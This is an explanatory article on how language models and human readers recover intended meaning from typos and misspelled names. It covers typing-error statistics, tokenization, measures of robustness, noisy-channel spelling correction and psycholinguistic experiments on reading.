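# Do language models understand what users mean despite typos and misspelled names?

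## Typing errors, user intent and what robust means

People who type questions to a chatbot make mistakes, and mostly they expect a sensible answer anyway. The large language model behind the chatbot, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, receives only the characters. Its reply should fit the user intent, which is what the person wants the model to do or answer, as distinct from what they typed. The accidental errors that get in between make up ordinary noise: slips of the finger, misspellings, autocorrect substitutions, missing punctuation and mangled names. (Deliberate misspelling meant to defeat a model's safeguards is a separate subject.)

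Here is one question, typed cleanly and then with three different errors:

- When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize for chemistry?
- When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Przie for chemistry?
- When did Marie Curie win the Noble Prize for chemistry?
- When did Mary Curry win the Nobel Prize for chemistry?

A good reader answers "1911" every time, but works out each error differently. "Przie" isn't a word, and "Prize" is the only likely word that close to it. "Noble" is a word, and autocorrect may well have put it there. A spell-checker that looks up each word separately would miss the error. The reader catches it only by knowing that the famous prize is the Nobel. "Mary Curry" is harder still, because plenty of real people could have that name. The reader works out that it means Marie Curie from the prize and the subject. If the question had been "When was Mary Curry born?", a careful reader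 would probably have to ask who was meant.

### The kinds of error

Most work on typing errors starts from four basic types. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a nonsense sentence about colorless green ideas. In a replacement, the typist hits a neighboring key instead of the right one ("ideaa" for "ideas"). In an insertion, the typist hits an extra key along with the intended one ("greenm"). A deletion leaves out a letter ("Coorless"). A transposition swaps two adjacent letters ("furioulsy"), typically when one hand gets ahead of the other.

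Zhao and colleagues built a typo generator based on keyboard layout and compared it with one that makes the same four edits at random. English-speaking judges found about 10 of 15 sentences from the keyboard-based generator natural, compared with fewer than 5 of 15 from the random one. An experiment that scatters random letters through a prompt therefore tests errors that people rarely make.

Misspellings have a different cause from keyboard slips. Someone who types "recieve" may have hit every key they meant to hit, in which case the position of the keys doesn't explain the error and they will probably repeat it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) simulate the two separately in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, taking misspellings from a list of more than 13,000 groups of commonly misspelled words and generating keyboard slips from the keyboard layout.

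A real-word error produces another valid word, such as "Noble" for "Nobel". A simple slip can cause one, as when an extra "r" turns "sting" into "string". Autocorrect often causes them because it replaces words it doesn't recognize with ones it does.

Misspelled names pose a separate problem because no dictionary lists every name, and an odd spelling may be correct. Some cases are still easy. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for the capital of "Crance". It replied that the user probably meant France, and gave Paris. Only one country fits "Crance", but most misspelled surnames could match more than one name.

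The four slips describe errors in alphabetic writing. Writers of Japanese and Chinese usually type sounds, which software then converts into characters, and the conversion adds other kinds of errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that most robustness studies focus on English and pay little attention to conversion errors.

### What the model receives

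A language model reads text as tokens rather than letter by letter. A separate component, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, the list of values it takes as input. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that one tokenizer might cut "dogs" into "dog" and "s", so that the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog", while another keeps "dogs" whole.

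The most widely used tokenization method keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. A typo turns a frequent word into a rare string, so one wrong letter can change the input a great deal. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "development", which is a single token. The misspelling "develoment" becomes three tokens ("de", "vel" and "oment"), and "develfopment" becomes four ("dev", "elf", "op" and "ment"). In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token, but "youneg" splits into "you" and "neg".

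To a person, "develoment" looks almost exactly like "development". The model receives the two spellings as different tokens, each with its own number and vector, so any likeness between them has to come from what it learned in training. Typos vary in how much they disrupt the input. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokenizer built from web text, where "teh" is common, is more likely to have a token for "teh". Some typos replace one token with another without splitting the word any further.

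### How often people leave errors in

The largest counts of typing errors come from a typing-test website. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) recorded 168,960 volunteers using physical keyboards to copy fifteen English sentences each, as quickly and accurately as they could. The error rate for a sentence was the fewest single-character changes that would turn the typed version into the original, divided by the length of the longer version. On average, people left 1.17% of characters wrong, and nine in ten left less than 2.66%. They made more errors while typing, and pressed a delete key an average of 2.29 times per sentence.

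*How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) reports that 37,370 people given the same task on mobile devices got 2.34% of characters wrong, twice the rate on physical keyboards. Replacements made up 55.6% of the errors, deletions a third and insertions the rest. Phone users also pressed backspace less often, possibly because fixing mistakes is awkward on a touchscreen. Among those who used any typing aid, autocorrect changed about 8% of words. That figure includes correct changes, so it isn't autocorrect's error rate.

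These are rates per character, whereas experiments on language models usually report a typo rate, the share of words in a test prompt that the experimenter has corrupted. If errors fell independently and every word had five letters, an error rate of 1.17% per character would affect about 6% of words, and 2.34% would affect about 11%. Errors tend to cluster, so the true shares are probably lower. Zhao and colleagues test models at typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, and only the 10% rate seems close to ordinary typing.

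Copying a sentence on a typing site is different from writing a quick message. Komninos, Dunlop and colleagues (2018), in *A glimpse of mobile text entry errors and corrective behaviour*, logged the real phone messages of 12 people for 28 days, with autocorrect switched off. An average session had only 34 keystrokes, and about two words per session failed a spell-check when the person moved on to the next word. That count could overstate the errors left in the messages, because people may have gone back and fixed some of them, and the checker flagged any word missing from its dictionary, which would include slang and names.

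A spell-checker raised many such false alarms on *PromptSet* (2024), a collection of prompts that programmers had written into their software. It flagged close to 28,000 errors, which a filter for capitalized words and code cut to 16,989. Two of the paper's authors then checked 200 of these by hand and judged only 33% to 40% to be genuine. On that basis, they estimate that about one prompt in eight contains a typo.

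A much higher figure circulates for chatbots. Wang and colleagues had the model GPT-4 label 500 inputs from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It labelled over 40% as containing typographical errors, grammatical mistakes or unrelated content alongside the main request. David and colleagues cite this work for their statement that over 40% of real user inputs contain typographical errors or grammatical noise, but the figure also includes inputs with unrelated content, which has nothing to do with typing. The figure is also a share of messages, not words, so a long message could be included because of one missing comma.

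Even so, it isn't far out of line with the keystroke data. If 6% of words contain an error, a ten-word message has about a 46% chance of containing at least one. A large minority of messages to chatbots probably contain an error, usually a small one.

People may take less care when writing to a chatbot than to a person. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) compared customers' messages to human agents with messages to a chatbot, using another language model to score them. Grammar scored 5.3% higher in the messages to humans, but informativeness and clarity did not differ significantly, so people seem to correct their writing less with a chatbot while still saying what they want.

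Tests that use artificial users can miss this. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, ran 1,000 real chatbot conversations through an automatic grammar checker and got an error rate of 9.17. Users simulated by GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 scored about 2 to 3 on the same measure. Simulated users don't always make fewer errors, since GPT-5.2, told simply to act as a human user, scored 9.91. But a chatbot that does well with the tidier simulations has been tested on few of the errors real users make.

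### Four meanings of robust

Researchers call a model robust to noise if errors in the input don't do much harm. There are at least four ways to make this definition precise, and a model can be robust under one but not another.

The usual standard is accuracy: the model gets the same share of questions right with typos as without. A stricter one is that individual answers stay put. The flip rate measures this as the share of cases in which the model's decision changes between the clean and the noisy version of one prompt. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions twice, once clean and once with typos, with these invented results:

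| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 68 | 12 |
| Wrong when clean | 12 | 8 |

The typos changed 24 of the 100 answers, a flip rate of 24%. Accuracy stayed at 80% because 12 answers went from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. The usual standard compares only accuracy, so it would show no effect, even though users whose answers became wrong were worse off.

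The typos probably didn't cause all 24 flips. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. Suppose a model gives its favored answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them gives that answer, which happens with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If all 100 questions were like that, about 18 answers would flip between two runs of the clean prompts, and the typos would account for only about 6 of the 24 flips. Measuring the effect of typos therefore also requires running the clean prompts twice and counting how many answers flip.

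By a third standard, a model is robust if it still works out what the user wants, even if the wording or content of its reply changes. David and colleagues call an edit intent-preserving if a human reader would see the same intent in both versions, and behavior-preserving if the model's response doesn't change. They compared three small open models' responses to clean and corrupted prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that the model had interpreted both prompts as the same request in 94.6% of 594 pairs, but that the responses were equivalent in substance in only 76.6%.

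That gap is the best evidence here that understanding a request and answering it consistently are different abilities, but it should be interpreted with care. Half of the comparisons used prompts with a typo in every second word, far more than in ordinary typing. With a lighter set of three or four character edits, the responses were equivalent in 82% to 96% of pairs, depending on the model and the type of request. The study also didn't run the clean prompts a second time for comparison. This is a minor limitation because the models always took the most probable next token, so a second run should have given nearly the same text. A better control would have been another trivial edit, such as a harmless change of wording, to test whether typos affect the answer more than other small changes do.

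All three standards reward a model for keeping its answer the same, even if it does so by ignoring the question. A model that replied "1911" to every question about Marie Curie's Nobel Prize would have a flip rate of zero, but if the user changes "chemistry" to "physics", the right answer is 1903. So a fourth standard is needed, which is that the model still responds to edits that change the meaning. These edits can be as small as a typo. For example, "The mushrooms are now safe to eat" and "the mushrooms are not safe to eat" differ by one letter.

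Zhao and colleagues' typo generator leaves numbers unchanged, whether written in digits or words, because changing a number changes the question, and a model that correctly answered the question as typed would be marked wrong. They accept that this makes the noise slightly less realistic. The choice seems right for a benchmark, but real users do mistype numbers, and the test doesn't measure how a model handles those errors. It also doesn't measure over-correction, where a model replaces what the user meant with something more common. To ignore the error in "Przie" and still notice "physics", a model needs some way to weigh what people are likely to mean against what they typed, as spelling correctors have long done explicitly.

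## How spelling correctors work out the intended word

Statistical spelling correctors treat a typed word as evidence of what the typist meant. Most of them use a noisy channel, a model in which an intended message gets corrupted on its way and the receiver has to infer the original. The corrector lists the words the typist might have meant, scores each one and chooses the highest:

score = P(typed | intended) × P(intended)

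A spelling corrector needs two probabilities to work out the intended word. The likelihood is how probable the typed letters would be if the typist had intended a given word. A corrector that ignored it would replace every typo with the most common word on its list. The prior is how probable the word is before taking the typed letters into account, and it lets the corrector favor everyday words over rare ones that fit the typed letters equally well.

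The score comes from Bayes' rule:

P(intended | typed) = P(typed | intended) × P(intended) / P(typed)

The divisor, P(typed), is the same for every candidate, so leaving it out doesn't change which one wins.

### Finding the candidates

A corrector lists the candidates by looking for words with a small edit distance from the typed one. In its basic version, edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one string into another. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, use the typo "graffe", which is one change away from "giraffe", two from "graf" and three from "grail".

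A computer works this out by comparing longer and longer beginnings of the two strings. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of one string and the first j letters of the other. It is the smallest of three numbers:

- D(i−1, j) + 1
- D(i, j−1) + 1
- D(i−1, j−1), plus 1 if the two latest letters differ

Spelling correctors often also count a swap of two adjacent letters as one change. "Przie" is then one change from "Prize" instead of two.

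Damerau (1964), in *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors*, assumed that any word missing from the dictionary had at most one wrong, missing or extra letter, or one swapped pair of letters. The program searched the dictionary for a word that one such error could have turned into the misspelling. On garbled text, it correctly identified over 95% of errors of these types. But sometimes several dictionary words are one error away from the misspelling, and the corrector has to choose among them.

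### The "acress" example

Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*, built a program to make that choice. It took words that a standard spell-checker had rejected and attached a probability to each possible correction. Their main example is "acress", an unusually hard case that they chose to illustrate all four kinds of slip. Six words are one change away:

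| Intended word | Slip that gives "acress" | Times in the news text | Likelihood, per million | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acres | extra "s", in either of two places | 2,879 | 32 and 34 | 45% |
| actress | missing "t" | 1,343 | 117 | 37% |
| across | "e" for "o" | 8,436 | 9.3 | 18% |
| access | "r" for "c" | 2,280 | 0.2 | 0% |
| caress | "ac" for "ca" | 4 | 1.6 | 0% |
| cress | extra "a" | 0 | 1.4 | 0% |

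The program estimates each word's prior probability from its count in 44 million words of Associated Press news reports. It adds half an occurrence to each count so that "cress" doesn't get a prior of zero. Church and Gale (1991) point out in *Probability scoring for spelling correction* that with a prior of zero, the program would reject a word just because it hadn't come up in the training text.

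The likelihood comes from counting slips. Typists wrote "c" for "ct" 55 times in about 470,000 opportunities, or 117 times per million. Kernighan and colleagues had no list of corrected typos to count from, so they started by assuming all slips were equally likely. They ran the program on the typos in the news reports, counted the slips implied by its own corrections, and repeated the process with the new counts.

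The last column is the product of the two factors, scaled so that the column adds up to 100%. "Acres" ranks first only because there are two ways to get from it to "acress". Each way contributes 21% to 23%, so neither alone would put it above "actress".

"Acres" is also wrong. The news report described someone as a "stellar and versatile acress" with a "combination of sass and glamour", so the intended word was "actress". Jurafsky and Martin repeat the calculation with word counts from a different collection of 404 million words. These counts are also a reasonable prior, but they give a different wrong answer, with "across" narrowly beating "actress".

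The neighboring words show that "acress" was meant to be "actress". In Jurafsky and Martin's collection, "actress" and "across" are equally likely to follow "versatile", but "whose" is about 170 times as likely to come after "actress" as after "across". Leaving out the "t" is also a more common mistake than typing "e" for "o". Together, these differences make "actress" about 2,000 times as probable as "across". Jurafsky and Martin don't calculate a figure for "acres", but Kernighan and colleagues had already noted that "whose" fits an actress much better than acres.

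Kernighan and colleagues tested their spelling correction program on 564 typos that each had two possible corrections, and asked three judges to pick the right one. In 329 cases, at least two judges agreed on one of the two corrections, and the program chose the same one 87% of the time. Using only the likelihood (how probable the typo is given the intended word) lowered agreement to 80%, and using only the prior (how common the word is) lowered it to 75%. Each judge agreed with the other two at least 96% of the time, but the judges could see a few lines of surrounding text and the program couldn't. The judges were very reluctant to choose without that text.

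The program's probabilities were also fairly accurate. Among typos where it gave its first choice a probability of about 80%, it was right about 80% of the time. In a corrector, such probabilities help distinguish safe guesses from unsafe ones.

### Learning how people misspell

Many spelling mistakes involve more than one letter. Someone who writes "fisikle" for "physical" has made several changes, but they follow a pattern, such as replacing "ph" with "f" because they sound the same. Brill and Moore (2000), in *An Improved Error Model for Noisy Channel Spelling Correction*, include changes to groups of letters in the likelihood. Their model splits the intended word into pieces ("ph", "y", "s", "i", "c", "al"), matches each with a piece of the typed word ("f", "i", "s", "i", "k", "le"), and multiplies the probabilities of the matches.

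It also accounts for where in the word the change falls. People often write "reluctent" for "reluctant" but rarely "entler" for "antler", so "ent" for "ant" is likely at the end of a word and unlikely at the start.

Brill and Moore learned these probabilities from 8,000 common misspellings and tested them on another 2,000. Without a prior, their model ranked the correct word first 95.0% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a model based on single-letter changes like those in the earlier programs. They then added a prior based on the preceding words to test whether good use of context would make a good likelihood unnecessary. With the same prior, the new model still made about 74% fewer errors than the old one.

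That result should carry over, at least loosely, to language models. They are much better than these early programs at predicting which words fit a context, but they still have to learn from the misspellings in their training text which mistakes people tend to make.

### When the typed word might be right

The programs described so far correct only words that aren't in the dictionary, so they miss errors that produce another real word. Jurafsky and Martin cite studies in which these real-word errors made up 25% to 40% of spelling errors. To catch them, a corrector has to treat every word as a possible mistake.

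*Context based spelling correction* (Mays, Damerau and Mercer, 1991) describes a program that works out the intended word by comparing whole sentences. It takes the typed sentence, generates every version in which one word is replaced by a similar-looking word, and scores them all. The program detected 76% of simple errors, such as "fig" for "fog", and corrected 73%.

This method also needs the probability that the typist typed a word as intended, usually written α. The typed word gets a likelihood of α, and the alternatives share the remaining 1 − α. If α were zero, the corrector would have to change every word that had an alternative. A value that is above zero but still too low makes the corrector replace correctly typed rare words with common ones.

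Jurafsky and Martin use the phrase "two of thew" to show that the best correction depends on how careful the typist is assumed to be. "Thew" is a real but very rare word for muscular strength. If typists get 95% of words right, "the" is about 35 times as likely as "thew" to be the intended word. Now suppose they get 99.9% right, and that every kind of slip becomes fifty times rarer as a result. With the same prior, "thew" is then about 1.5 times as likely as "the".

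Names suffer most from a bad setting, because most of them are rare. Wilcox-O'Hearn (2014), in *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction*, took text from Wikipedia and replaced about one word in 200 with a random word one change away. The prior came from a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. When the model only had to say which of two sentences was the original and which the altered copy, it was right 94.9% of the time. It did much worse when any word could be wrong:

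| Assumed share of words typed correctly | Real errors it changed | Changed words that were real errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 18% |
| 99.5% | 59% | 38% |
| 99.95% | 41% | 61% |

About 99.5% of the words were actually correct, so the middle row uses the right error rate, but even there most of the changed words had been correct. This happens because correct words vastly outnumber errors. If one correct word in 20 resembles another word that the trigram model rates as more probable, 200 words will contain about ten of these and only one real error.

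Common false corrections included "Riddle" to "Middle", "Beatty" to "Beauty" and "Lucia" to "Lucian". In an article about someone named Beatty, the program could get the name wrong every time it appeared. It also kept changing "engines" to "engine" in an article about jet engines that used "engines" 79 times. A human reader would take the repetition as a sign that the writer meant the word. Wilcox-O'Hearn suggests that a corrector could do something similar by raising the prior probability of words that have appeared recently.

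Commercial systems are more cautious. *Using the Web for Language Independent Spellchecking and Autocorrection* (Whitelaw, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2009) describes a Google system that treats a word as misspelled only if the best alternative scores higher by a set margin. It never treats a number as misspelled. Its list of possible words is the ten million most frequent strings in a large sample of web pages, so it includes many names and products that ordinary dictionaries leave out. This helps with misspelled famous names, like "Schwarznegger", but less with names that hardly appear online.

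### From words to requests

The same reasoning works for whole messages, and psychologists have used it to explain how people read sentences with errors in them. For a chatbot, the thing to infer is the request:

P(intent | text) ∝ P(text | intent) × P(intent)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", because the formula again leaves out the divisor. The prior is now how likely people are to want something, given the conversation so far. The likelihood is harder to get, because people can word the same request in many ways and make different mistakes in each. It is a sum over the possible wordings:

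P(text | intent) = Σ P(text | wording) × P(wording | intent)

The sum weights each wording by how likely someone with that intent is to choose it and how likely it is to become the text the chatbot received.

A user might ask, "How do I get moud off leather boots?" "Moud" is one change away from "mud", "mold" and the British spelling "mould". In this invented example, the probabilities are 40% for "mud", 35% for "mould" and 25% for "mold". "Mud" is the likeliest word, but "mould" and "mold" make the same request and together have 60%, so the user is more likely to be asking about the fungus. This calculation adds the probabilities of two spellings of one request, just as the "acress" calculation added those of two routes to one word. A system that changed "moud" to the likeliest word before answering would explain how to clean off mud.

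A chatbot can understand a message without recovering every word. In "How do I kill the black moud around my shower?", the word "kill" rules out "mud", so the request is clear. It may be impossible to tell whether the user meant to type "mold" or "mould", but the answer would be the same either way.

A system can also work out every word and still not know what the user wants. The words in "Can you chekc this letter?" are clear, but the user could want the spelling corrected, an opinion on the tone, or help deciding whether the letter is a scam. An earlier message might settle this, but perfect spelling correction wouldn't. The formula also doesn't determine how sure a system should be before it acts on its best guess, because that depends on how bad a mistake would be.

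Inferring the request also handles a case that word correctors leave out. Kernighan and colleagues assume that typists know which words they want to type. But someone who has only heard of Marie Curie may believe that her name is "Mary Curry" and type exactly that, so a corrector that recovers the intended wording would leave it alone. The longer formula treats "Mary Curry" as one of the wordings that a person asking about Marie Curie might choose, and the mention of a Nobel Prize makes it likely that they mean her.

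A language model doesn't have to do these calculations explicitly. The formula describes what a good guess would take into account, and it is most useful as a standard to compare the model's behavior with.

### Where the assumptions fail

The noisy channel gives the best guess only if its probabilities are accurate, and the error rate is one of the hardest to estimate. Brill and Moore say it varies widely and is difficult to measure. Their own results didn't depend much on the value they chose, probably because they only corrected strings that weren't in the dictionary, so the typed word was never a candidate. The error rate matters much more when a typo may itself be a real word. When Wilcox-O'Hearn raised the true error rate from one word in 200 to one in 20 and kept the 95% setting, the share of changed words that were actually errors rose from 18% to 69%.

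Some chatbot users type carefully and others make many typos. If a chatbot assumes the same error rate for everyone, it will "correct" careful writers' rare words when that rate is too high for them and take other people's typos literally when it is too low. The obvious remedy is to estimate the rate from the message, because a strange word is more likely to be a typo in a message full of typos than in a spotless one.

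Whitelaw and colleagues deal with the problem by giving the prior an adjustable weight:

score = P(typed | intended) × P(intended)^λ

If both probabilities were exact, the best value of λ would be 1. On their data it was 5.77, and it ranged from 0.82 with no neighboring words to 6.89 with at least four on each side. The weight partly makes up for a misjudged error rate, and it also reflects how far the system can trust the prior given the available context. But a single value chosen for average performance can still be wrong for a particular person.

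The prior can also be wrong for a particular user even if it is right for people in general. If the user means their local councillor, Mary Curry, a prior based on how often people mention each name will wrongly favour the physicist Marie Curie. Better statistics about the public won't fix this, because most people who type something close to that name may well mean the physicist. Only information about this user would help, such as an earlier message about the council.

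Some errors leave no usable evidence of the intended word. Wilcox-O'Hearn's program changed "billion" to "million", and both words fit almost any sentence about money. Choosing between them takes knowledge of the facts, and Wilcox-O'Hearn suspects even this may not always be enough. The user may also be asking because they don't know the facts.

Finally, the model treats errors as accidents, but some are deliberate. A scammer signs an email "Amazom" because readers tend to correct the misspelling without noticing. If the recipient asks a chatbot whether an email from "Amazom" is genuine, the misspelling is the best evidence in the message, and a chatbot that silently corrects it will lose that evidence.

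## How people read through errors

People usually understand misspelled or garbled text without deliberately working out what was meant, so human readers are the natural comparison for a language model. But errors slow people down, and the habits that help them understand typos also lead them to misread correct sentences and overlook wrong names.

### What jumbled letters cost

In September 2003, a text made of jumbled words spread across the internet. It claimed that the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in the right place. One version credited the discovery to Cambridge University, though nobody there had done any such research.

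Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, studied how 30 students at the University of Durham read jumbled words. The students read 80 sentences while a camera system tracked their eyes. In the jumbled versions, the researchers swapped letters in every content word longer than four letters, about 40% of all words.

| Where the letters were swapped | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
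|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | could, solve, problem | 255 | |
| Inside the word | cuold, slove, probelm | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | coudl, sloev, problme | 189 | 26% |
| At the beginning | oculd, oslve, rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered comprehension questions accurately, but half said there were a few words they hadn't understood. Their eyes also stopped more often and for longer on the jumbled versions. When the beginnings of words were jumbled, 21.5% of those stops were returns to earlier text, compared with 15.0% in normal reading.

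The popular claim is partly right. People can read many jumbled words, but letter order matters, and even the mildest jumbles slow reading somewhat. Rayner and colleagues think they underestimated the slowdown because they left short words unchanged. They also swapped only neighboring letters, whereas the rule in the 2003 text allows any rearrangement of the middle letters. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a research group in Cambridge, gives the example of "rrceaesh" for "research", which follows the rule but is much harder to read than a word with only neighboring letters swapped.

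Replacing letters in a word slows readers more than swapping them, which keeps all the correct letters. In an earlier experiment that Rayner and colleagues describe, putting dissimilar letters inside words ("prkylem" for "problem") tripled reading time, and putting them at the beginning ("fyoblem") quadrupled it. Replacements made up more than half of the errors in the large study of phone typing, so the famous jumbled text makes people seem better at reading ordinary typos than they are. However, ordinary messages contain far fewer misspelled words than the texts in these experiments.

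### Reading what the writer probably meant

An error can also change a sentence's meaning while leaving every word correctly spelled. "The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle received the daughter. Many readers take it to mean that the daughter received the candle, as if the writer had dropped the word "to". The noisy channel explains this the same way it explains spelling correction, except that the reader chooses between whole sentences.

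Suppose people describe mothers giving candles to daughters a thousand times as often as mothers giving daughters to candles, and writers drop "to" once in a thousand times. These figures cancel out, so both readings are equally probable. The probability of the ordinary reading would rise to 67% if writers dropped "to" twice as often, or fall to 33% if people described the strange event twice as often. If the ordinary reading required two such slips instead of one, its probability would be about 0.1%.

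Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested whether people's readings shift in these ways. Participants read implausible sentences mixed in with ordinary ones, and answered a question about each, such as "Did the daughter receive something/someone?" Anyone who said yes about the candle sentence had given up the literal meaning. Gibson (2016), in *Language processing over a noisy channel*, gives the results:

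| Implausible sentences | Literal readings |
|---|---|
| Two words away from a plausible sentence ("The ball kicked the girl") | 93.4% |
| One word away from a plausible sentence | 56.1% |
| – a word seems to be missing ("The mother gave the candle the daughter") | 46.0% |
| – a word seems to have been added ("The mother gave the daughter to the candle") | 66.1% |
| One word away, with errors in half of the ordinary sentences | 42.7% |
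| One word away, with more implausible sentences in the test | 72.6% |

Every shift went in the predicted direction. The difference between missing and added words comes from the number of possible slips. A writer who drops one word at random from an eight-word sentence has a one in eight chance of dropping "to". A writer who adds a random word is far less likely to pick "to" from the whole vocabulary and put it in the right place. The actual gap between the two kinds of sentence was modest, probably because readers know that real slips tend to add small, common words.

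The last two rows matter most for chatbots. Readers trusted a sentence's wording less when they saw more errors around it, and more when they saw more strange sentences. They seem to have adjusted both their estimate of the error rate and their prior during a short experiment, which a corrector with fixed settings can't do.

How people interpret an absurd sentence also depends on the task they are given. "The ball kicked the girl" would make sense if the writer had swapped the two nouns, but people answering yes-or-no questions rarely read it that way. Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, found the same reluctance with German sentences, but people often swapped the nouns when asked to correct the sentences instead. Bader and Meng suggest that the task changes how probable an absurd meaning seems. Someone asked to fix a sentence has been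 told that it is wrong, while someone answering a question about it may assume that the absurdity is intended. A comparison between people and models is therefore only fair if both get the same instructions.

People also appear to know which mistakes are common. In *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, Qian and Levy (2026) had about 220 people correct sentences like "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed." The writer could have meant "is" or "gifts". Adding an "s" is the smaller change, but most people corrected the verb, which speakers get wrong more often than the noun. They were more willing to change the noun when the subject as written was implausible. Across sentence types, the error rates implied by their corrections were close to those in experiments on how people speak.

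To fit these corrections, Qian and Levy had to raise the prior to the power of 4.1. For a perfectly calibrated reader, the power would be 1. The higher value is similar to the weight in Google's spelling corrector, and it might mean that people rely too much on what they expect to read. But the prior came from ratings by 14 people. When Qian and Levy took it from GPT-2, an early language model, the best-fitting power was 0.56, which would suggest that people rely on their expectations too little. Their main result held with both priors, but the experiment doesn't settle whether people over-correct.

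### Careful inference or shallow reading

A rival explanation is that readers often don't work out the full meaning of a sentence. On the "good-enough" account, which the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues developed, people build only as much meaning as they need for the task. A well-known example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." The sentence states that the deer ran, but not what the man was hunting. Yet readers often answered yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?", and most of them also agreed that the deer ran into the woods. No grammatical reading allows both. On this account, readers first understood "the man hunted the deer" as a unit, and never fully gave up that reading when they reached "ran".

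Levy (2008), in *A noisy-channel model of rational human sentence comprehension under uncertain input*, showed that inference could produce the same answers. A reader who isn't sure they saw every word might suspect that the sentence was really "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", which is only one short word longer. Levy wrote a small grammar, with probabilities taken from a collection of American English, and had a program list the hundred most probable interpretations of each sentence while allowing for misread words. Interpretations in which the man hunted the deer were more common for the original sentence than for a version with a comma after "hunted", and people's answers follow the same pattern. This makes inference a possible explanation, but doesn't show that readers actually do it. The original sentence contains no error except perhaps a missing comma, so readers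 who do reason this way reach a wrong answer by a sensible method.

Brain recordings offer some evidence that readers repair errors rather than pass over them. In an experiment that Gibson describes, 24 people read that a storyteller could turn any incident into "an amusing antidote". "Antidote", mistakenly used for "anecdote", produced a late electrical response that grammatical mistakes also produce. "Hearse", which has no similar-looking correction, did not produce this response in the same place. Gibson's group interprets the response as a sign of correction. Other researchers have interpreted it as the brain detecting a grammatical error or reanalyzing the sentence, but all of these interpretations imply that the brain registered the error.

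The two accounts may be compatible. Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, argue that the noisy channel describes which interpretation a reader should reach, while good-enough processing describes how the reader gets there. A shortcut that usually gives the most probable meaning would fit both. In that case, experiments that record only people's final answers provide little evidence about which process produced them.

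The Moses illusion is less clearly a successful correction. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. The effect depends on how similar the wrong word is to the right one. People often fail to object when a question describes the cartoon dog Snoopy as a cat, but are more likely to notice if it describes him as a mouse.

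If the person asking mixed up the names, "two" is the answer they wanted, and a noisy-channel reader would give it too. But that reader, having inferred that the question was about Noah, could also mention the mistake, unlike a reader who never noticed it. Mentioning it matters if the asker believes that Moses built the ark, because answering only "two" would seem to confirm that belief. It matters even more when the wrong name belongs to a different real person.

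### How language models read the same sentences

Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, gave the candle sentences to two chatbots, the first version of ChatGPT and a small open model called Vicuna. They used 20 sentences and ran each one 1,000 times. Bader and Meng summarize how often people in the 2013 experiment gave the literal answer to sentences of this type, which allows a rough comparison of the non-literal readings:

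| | "To" seems to be missing | "To" seems to have been added |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 50% | about 40% |
| ChatGPT | 92% | 56% |
| Vicuna | 54% | 47% |

Vicuna's figures are misleading, although they look the most like people's. Vicuna also gave the "non-literal" answer to 37% of plausible sentences, where people are almost always right. It was often getting the question wrong, and the difference between its two figures could easily be chance. ChatGPT made this mistake with only 3% of the plausible sentences. Like people, it was more willing to assume that a word was missing than that one had been added, but it gave up the literal meaning much more readily than people did, at least when "to" was missing.

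Cai and colleagues also asked the chatbots trivia questions with a wrong word in them, such as the one about Snoopy, and told them to reply "wrong" if they spotted a mistake. ChatGPT did so for 13% of the questions with a closely related wrong word and 17% of those with a more distant one. Cai and colleagues count this as a human-like illusion because ChatGPT caught the closer words less often. But the difference was small and no longer statistically significant once they removed examples that had appeared in published papers. More importantly, even after a warning to look for errors, ChatGPT missed more than 80% of them and Vicuna missed about 98%.

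These chatbots date from 2022 and 2023, and models have improved a lot since then, but better models don't necessarily read more literally. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tested people and a range of models on sentences like the one about the deer, with the same questions. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 78% correctly, and stronger models resembled people more than weaker ones did.

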